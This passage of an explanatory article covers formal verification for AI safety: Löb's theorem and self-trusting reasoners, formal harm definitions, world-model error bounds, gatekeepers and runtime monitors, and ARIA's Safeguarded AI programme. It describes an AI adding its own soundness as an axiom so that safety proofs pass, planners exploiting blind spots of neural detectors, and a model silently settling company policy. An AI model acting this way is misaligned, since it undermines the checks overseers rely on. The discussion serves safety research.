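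Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two given numbers, the reasoner is certain that it does. This works even for the sentence G, "the probability of G is below 1/2". If the probability were below 1/2, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make the probability 1. If it were above 1/2, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, which would make the probability 0. That leaves exactly 1/2, where the reasoner cannot tell whether the probability is exactly at the boundary or slightly to one side. The reasoner therefore knows its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect, and this small gap is enough to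 avoid a contradiction. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox comes back in almost the same form.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, made this kind of self-trust computable. Their algorithm treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as market prices and keeps adjusting them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. In time it becomes nearly certain that its theory has no proof of a contradiction below a certain length, and that length can grow as fast as any computable function. It also comes to trust its later probabilities: given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 90%, it already assigns that statement about 90% or more. However, these guarantees hold only in the long run, with no known date by which the algorithm will be reliable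 on a given question, so they give a developer no bound on the risk of a particular replacement next week. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

The problem remains for real reasoners, which have limited time and memory. For any fixed length *k*, T can prove "if P has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then P", since it can check every string up to that length. But the number of strings grows exponentially with *k*, so a useful argument would have to cover long proofs without listing them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for this setting. Roughly, if a theory has a uniform proof that bounded proofs of a family of statements can be relied on, it already proves all but finitely many of those statements.

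Bounded reasoners therefore still face the obstacle, but they gain a way to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. It is provable from their code that if their cooperation is provable, they cooperate. By Löb's theorem, their cooperation is then provable, so neither is stuck waiting for the other. Unlike earlier schemes, Critch's does not require each program to recognise the other as an identical copy. The programs' trust comes from how their decisions depend on each other, and it gives neither program a proof that its theory is sound.

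One can also weaken the logic itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referring sentences, and offers two replacements. A logic that keeps such sentences can block Löb's argument only by weakening fact (a), (b) or (c). For instance, an agent without (b) may know A and know that A implies B without knowing B.

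MIRI's *New report* (2015) acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, and Fallenstein and Soares show that it runs into the Löbian obstacle. As MIRI expected, recent coding agents that edit their own code don't rely on proofs and instead favour changes that raise their benchmark scores. Testing avoids Löb's theorem because it doesn't guarantee that a change is an improvement. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its later modifications will turn out.

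### What the theorems leave possible

A fixed checker can verify any particular proof. When Lean's kernel accepts a proof of P, it has checked each step from the axioms to P, and this doesn't require Lean to prove that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because Lean does prove P. People who rely on the result have to believe that Lean's axioms are sound, but they can have other grounds for that belief. Lean is young, but its logic is closely related to ZFC, and mathematicians have used ZFC and its immediate forerunners for about a century without finding a contradiction.

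A stronger theory can also prove that a weaker one is sound. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the Lean checkers that come with correctness proofs rely on assumptions in a similar way. The same question then arises for the stronger theory, which nobody has proved sound without using a still stronger one. As in the rest of mathematics, every such chain ends in assumptions that people accept without proof.

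Even self-modification is possible if the checker stays fixed. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite, or reducing the second agent to an assistant that proves theorems and never acts. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying systems accept only changes that come with proofs, which makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system. Suppose every new version of an agent must come with a proof that it leaves all files outside /work unchanged, and the agent cannot alter the checker that tests the proof. Someone who trusts the checker can then conclude that the rule will hold through any number of new versions, without the agent ever having to prove that the checker is sound.

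The theorems do apply to a system that tries to certify its own standard of proof, or that of an equally strong successor, without outside assumptions. Even if that problem were solved, proofs about the physical world would not be certain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent has to assume prior probabilities for the environments it might be in, and argues that the agent's proofs about its environment are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations.

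### Does writing a safety specification count as self-certification?

The best argument that it doesn't is that ordinary specifications don't mention proofs. The rule about files outside /work, for example, mentions only files and actions. An AI can write the rule, write a program and prove in T that the program obeys it, and a kernel can then check the proof. None of this requires proving in T that T is sound. Löb's theorem doesn't bear on whether the rule matches what the user wants, because a user's intention is not a formula. A person working in T can't prove T sound either, so a human author has no advantage here.

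The best argument on the other side starts from what the specification of a very capable system would have to cover. Such a system may install new versions of itself, build other agents and meet situations that nobody listed. Its author will be tempted to let the system judge new cases by its own standard, with a clause such as "take an action only if you can prove that it is safe":

Takes(*a*) → □Safe(*a*).

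People want Takes(*a*) → Safe(*a*). Deriving this from the first formula for every action requires the principle □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*), which T cannot prove in general. An AI that wrote this clause and tried to prove in T that the clause keeps people safe would therefore fail, even if the clause works perfectly. If the AI could also revise its theory, it might add the missing principle as an axiom, and the proof would then succeed. But a theory that includes its own soundness as an axiom is inconsistent, so it proves every action safe.

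This second argument is correct about systems with such a clause, but the clause would cause the same problem if a person had written it. Löb's theorem applies when an AI decides that its own proofs are good enough. An AI can write a specification and decide *what must be proven* without running into the theorem, as long as it has no say over *what counts as a proof*. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that the AI may not write the proof checker ensures this, provided the rule also covers the axioms. People can then supply the missing principle as an assumption about one fixed checker that they have had time to examine. If the AI later asks for a new axiom because a safety proof fails without it, they should suspect the axiom first.

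## Can such specifications cover an AI that acts in the open world?

Nearly all the specifications discussed so far describe files, numbers or memory, which a computer can inspect directly. The rule that an agent must leave everything outside /work unchanged compares two states of a disk. Suppose the same user buys a household robot and wants a rule that it must never harm anyone. Her specification needs a term for harm, and the proof needs a world model that predicts how the robot's movements will affect people.

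### A formal definition of harm

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formal definition of harm in 2022. The 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, which Halpern co-wrote, cites their work as a possible basis for safety specifications.

The definition uses a *causal model*, a set of equations for how each event depends on others, so that one can calculate what would have happened after a different action. It gives every outcome a *utility*, a number for how good the outcome is for the person concerned. It also sets a *default* utility as a reference point. In simplified form, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

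1. The outcome has a lower utility than the default.
2. Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Suppose the robot carries hot tea past a seated man, spills it and burns him. Being unhurt has utility 10, being burned has utility 4, and the default is 10. The robot harmed him because the outcome is below the default and he would have been unhurt if the robot had waited. If the robot then cools the burn and raises his utility to 6, he is still below the default, but leaving him alone would have been worse, so cooling the burn fails the second condition and is not a harm. Under the first condition, failing to do him a favour is not a harm either. If the robot could have brought him a slice of cake and didn't, his utility is still 10, which is not below the default.

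The second condition refers to causation because simply comparing outcomes with and without the robot can give the wrong answer. If the robot had not burned the man, a loose shelf might have tipped a kettle over him a moment later. He would then have been no better off without the robot, even though the robot burned him. In Halpern's account of causation, we handle such cases by holding some facts fixed, here that the kettle never reached him, and asking what difference the robot made.

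The default is harder to agree on. Suppose a neighbour collapses with a heart attack and the robot keeps vacuuming when it could have called an ambulance. If the default is ordinary health, the robot harmed him, because he is below that default and a call would have helped. If the default is whatever would have happened without the robot, the robot did not harm him. People disagree about whether failing to help is a harm, and their answer may depend on whether the robot was there to clean the floor or to look after him.

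In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann gives an example of the second kind of specification, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing. Ammann directs the programme of that name at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An AI could write either version without a logical mistake, and a proof checker would accept both, but the choice between them is a value judgement.

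### When a neural network decides what counts

The definition takes facts such as "the man is burned" as given, but a robot receives only readings from its cameras and other sensors. Nobody has written a formula that says which arrays of pixels show a person. At level 4 of the ladder of specifications, designers fill such gaps with a *neural predicate*, a trained network that decides whether a concept applies. The robot's rule might then be:

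At every time *t*, if N(image at *t*) = "person nearby", the robot's speed is at most 0.2 metres per second.

Here N is the network. A verifier may be able to prove that the control program obeys this rule for every possible image. But the proof covers only N's output, not whether a person is actually there. If N fails to detect a child under a blanket, the robot can drive at full speed without breaking the rule. If N misses one person in 500, and the robot encounters people 1,000 times, the rule will fail to slow it about twice, however careful the proof is.

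The true number could be higher, because an error rate measured on ordinary images applies only to ordinary images. The Goodhart problem arises again here, because a planner that looks for the fastest permitted route will favor routes on which N detects nobody, including any from which N detects people poorly.

Neural networks cause much less trouble elsewhere in a verified system, where something can check their output. If a network steers the robot, the verifier can check its commands against the specification. Ammann also describes *neural certificates*, in which a trained network supplies a mathematical function whose existence implies that a system is safe, and a small checker tests whether the function has the required properties. When a network is part of the specification, its output is instead the standard used for checking.

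Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing the rule for the whole system where possible. Engineers can formally specify that a car must not touch anything, using real distances, even though nobody can formally define what it means for the car to recognise every object correctly. The world model then includes an assumption about how often the sensors miss an object, and engineers can measure and reduce that rate. If two detectors each miss one object in 500 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same object only once in 250,000 cases. The approach works for collisions because distance is a physical quantity, but it offers little help with a harm such as humiliation.

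### Errors in the world model

A proof about outcomes holds only while the world model is right. By the 2024 paper's bound, a guarantee over *n* steps, with a model error rate of at most ε per step, holds with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 37%. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

| Chance of a model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
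|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These are lower limits, and the system may do better because many wrong predictions cause no damage. The formula also assumes that the chance of an error stays below ε at every step, no matter how long the model has been right before it. That assumption fails if the model works well only until the robot reaches an unfamiliar building.

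Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write much of the world model for complicated settings. A language model could write it as a *probabilistic program*, which is ordinary, human-readable code that assigns explicit probabilities to events. They rank world models as they rank specifications. A black-box simulator is near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models proven to summarise the laws of physics correctly are higher still. An AI-written program could rank anywhere from the middle up, depending on how thoroughly people check it. They see predictive accuracy as a main difficulty.

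An AI-written world model is in one respect easier to test than an AI-written specification, because people can compare its predictions with events. But it takes a lot of data to show that an error rate is small. If a model makes no errors in *N* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without an error, and the result applies only to similar conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would undermine safety figures from earlier road tests.

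A system may also change the conditions it operates in by seeking out situations where the model predicts good results. If an AI wrote a model in which people always step aside for the robot, its plans would constantly rely on that mistake.

A cautious model can avoid some errors by predicting less. For example, it can include every path a person could take at up to 3 metres per second, and the verifier must show that the robot is safe on all of them. Researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it includes everything that can really happen and some things that can't. If the robot needs one second to stop, it has to stay more than 3 metres plus its own stopping distance from the person, so it may never be allowed to move in a narrow kitchen.

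Another possibility is to prove safety over shorter stretches. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, the chance of completing ten steps without a model error is 99%. Splitting a thousand steps into a hundred such stretches doesn't help by itself, since the chance of completing all of them without a model error is still 37%. It helps to add a monitor that compares the model with events as they happen and switches to a simpler backup controller when they diverge. If the monitor caught nine in ten model errors before they did any damage, the chance of completing a thousand steps without an uncaught error would be about 90%.

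### What critics say, and what defenders answer

In 2024 and early 2025, critics and defenders of guaranteed safe AI argued about whether the approach could work outside software. The critics noted that proofs are about symbols, not physical systems. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the physical descent or whether a transistor might fail during it. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only a fifth of the risk to software.

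Defenders pointed to bridges, which engineers build to stand for a century using tested models of steel and concrete whose limits they know. A computer could check that a bridge designed by an AI follows the same engineering rules. Critics answered that those rules were written for designers who want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still build in a weakness. The bridge example shows that models can support great confidence about the physical world, but not that they would remain reliable against a capable adversary, which defenders themselves say is necessary for safety against powerful AI.

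A further objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell of two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. No model would have the starting data either, since a map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Defenders replied that this objection assumes the wrong kind of prediction. A safety proof may need only an upper limit on some quantity, just as a physicist can prove that a swinging pendulum never rises above a certain height without calculating where it will be at a given moment.

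That reply works wherever somebody can supply the limit. Engineers know how to derive limits for energy, speed and temperature. One critic asked for a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and nobody offered one. A model that allowed every possible reaction to a sentence would have to include the worst one, so an AI could never prove that any sentence was safe to say. A prominent defence of the approach concedes the point and recommends the approach for electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

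The critics also doubted that weaker guarantees were worth having. If a machine makes a dangerous pathogen in 1% of attempts, an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get one, and 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Defenders answered that a specification can set a much lower limit. Both points are right, but the table above shows how small the model's errors would have to be to meet such a limit.

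The defenders have the better argument about whether a guarantee should need a monitor. The proof shows that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. Critics who say a guarantee shouldn't need a monitor do have a fair point about the name. In the discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, one participant proposed the clumsy but accurate "provable safety modulo assumptions".

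The critics accepted that AI would get better at proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications. AI has improved at proofs faster than most people expected, as the proofs for 123 software libraries show. Defenders predicted that AI assistants would also help experts write formal models by suggesting additions and finding surprising consequences. That is plausible for software and well-understood machines, but the success with proofs is weak evidence for it, because an AI can use a kernel to check a proof immediately but has no comparable way to confirm a model of a person.

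The critics' remaining objection is that a proof may not apply to the machine that people actually use. A hospital that receives a DNA synthesiser with a valid proof cannot easily check that the machine matches the proof and has no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. Someone who uses an AI over the internet can inspect even less. Defenders proposed cryptographic signatures and hardware that erases its keys if anyone tampers with it. These would help, but people would have to trust and inspect the hardware. Ammann still lists the problem among those that need research.

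A harder example from the debate is a program whose ordinary requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. To prove that the program is harmless, its author would need a model of that server and of every other system the program might reach. Some defenders would instead verify the server, because its owner can state a limited property such as "this server never crashes, whatever requests it receives." This is a sensible way to protect infrastructure from AI, but it covers only the targets that somebody has verified, and it can't extend to people, who can't be rewritten to meet a specification. It also doesn't prove that the AI itself is safe.

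### Bounded targets and open ones

The survivors among these objections do much more damage to some proposals than to others.

| Goal | What the specification mentions | What the world model must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A DNA synthesiser never makes a listed pathogen | Sequences and a list | The machine and attempts to tamper with it |
| A car follows a driving rulebook | Distances, speeds and priorities | The car, the road and how others may move |
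| A software agent stays within its permissions | Requests to tools, files and accounts | The systems behind those requests |
| An assistant never gives harmful advice | Harm to anyone | Everyone who might act on the advice |

The synthesiser has the simplest task. It compares each order with a list before making anything, and the proof has to show that nobody can bypass the comparison. Biologists decide what belongs on the list. They may omit a dangerous sequence, but everyone can see what the list contains. Dalrymple and colleagues count such machines among the easy early applications. Some defenders prefer a list of approved sequences, so that the machine refuses anything unknown. A proposed system that would judge the danger of any sequence is harder to specify, because it needs a model of how molecules cause disease.

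Driving rules depend more on assumptions about other people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, asked what minimum requirements every self-driving car should meet and how to verify them. Their answer, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines what a car must do to avoid causing an accident. If the car follows these rules, any accident it is involved in should be someone else's fault.

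A rule of this kind for following another car has to allow for the worst permitted case. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The car in front brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. The car behind takes half a second to respond, might still be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that half second, and then brakes at 4.

1. During the response time, the car behind covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
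2. It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop, which makes 65.4 metres in total.
3. The car in front stops within 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The safe gap is the difference, about 40 metres.

The proof takes four lines of school physics and covers every way the front car can brake within its limit. But if the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the car behind needs 65 metres to stop and has only 40, so it will crash without having broken the rule. Critics raised a similar worry about pedestrians who behave in ways the rules don't account for. The rules offer some protection here, because they require a car to be able to stop without coming within 50 centimetres of a pedestrian, even after a delayed response.

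Dalrymple and colleagues would combine many such rules in a *rulebook* that ranks them, so that a car may, for example, cross a lane marking to avoid hitting someone. They would also add a smaller set of core rules for situations the designers did not model. An AI could draft both, but the public should decide the ranking, because it determines whose safety takes lower priority when rules conflict.

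As an open-ended case, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. "You can take these two medicines together" may be true for most people but dangerous for a user with kidney disease who didn't mention it. A proof would need a model of the user's body, what she will do with the answer and whom she will pass it on to. They also consider a rule that the AI must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. This rule removes the need to model every consequence, but it requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Developers can still forbid particular things, such as instructions for making a listed poison, because each prohibition is limited in scope. As with any list of properties, though, nobody can prove that the list covers everything people mean by harmful advice.

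### Turning a written policy into rules for an agent

Software agents are the most promising case for AI-written safety rules. An agent acts through requests to tools, such as "refund this purchase" or "delete this file", and a conventional program can check each request before it takes effect. Companies also have written policies from which a model can draft the rules. Suppose one such policy reads: "The agent may refund purchases of up to £100 within 30 days. Larger refunds need a manager's approval." A model might formalise it in either of two ways:

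- Version A: the agent may refund a purchase if it cost at most £100 and is at most 30 days old, or if a manager has approved the refund.
- Version B: the agent may refund a purchase if it is at most 30 days old, and either it cost at most £100 or a manager has approved the refund.

The two versions disagree about whether the agent may refund a £150 purchase from 45 days ago with a manager's approval. The policy doesn't settle the question, so a model that picks one version without telling anyone has made company policy. As with other specifications, the remedy is to find a case where the versions differ and ask someone with the authority to decide. Both versions also allow the agent to refund the same purchase twice, which comparing them would not reveal.

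A company that relies on such rules should measure separately how many forbidden requests they allow and how many permitted ones they block. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests a day, ten of them forbidden, and the rules miss 5% of the forbidden requests and wrongly block 1% of the others. Staff will deal with about 100 wrongful refusals a day, while one forbidden request gets through every two days on average. The refusals will produce complaints, but a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to report it. The company will therefore face pressure to loosen the rules, whichever error costs it more.

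The results for short programming exercises suggest that the first draft of a long policy will contain mistakes. Those exercises had clear descriptions and known answers, which many company policies lack. But a wrong refund rule does limited damage and people can correct it the next day, so a company can learn from such errors in a way that the makers of a DNA synthesiser cannot.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

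The largest attempt to carry out the 2024 proposal is a British programme with £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, and centred on a *gatekeeper*, a system that lets an AI's output take effect only after a verifier has checked it against a specification and a world model. ARIA said the programme would succeed only if it showed that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain", and suggested energy networks and clinical trials.

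The plan has changed twice since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. General models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway, and he thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into tools for writing and checking formal models. It later cancelled a planned funding round for applications that combine software with physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus.

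ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not report that world models proved too difficult. Ammann, who has since taken over from Dalrymple, adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. She now puts more emphasis on making society's software and infrastructure harder to attack. The change therefore doesn't refute the original idea, but it leaves the most important part much less tested than ARIA had planned.

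The programme's existing projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. The team on one project, which covers medicine supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and begun work with industrial partners. ARIA describes this as progress towards safe deployment but reports no measured reduction in risk.

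Dalrymple's leading candidate for a cybersecurity demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar sites. This is a bounded target with a world model made mostly of software. In mid-2026 ARIA invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. The attackers can look for whatever the specifications and their assumptions left out, which the proofs cannot reveal. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.
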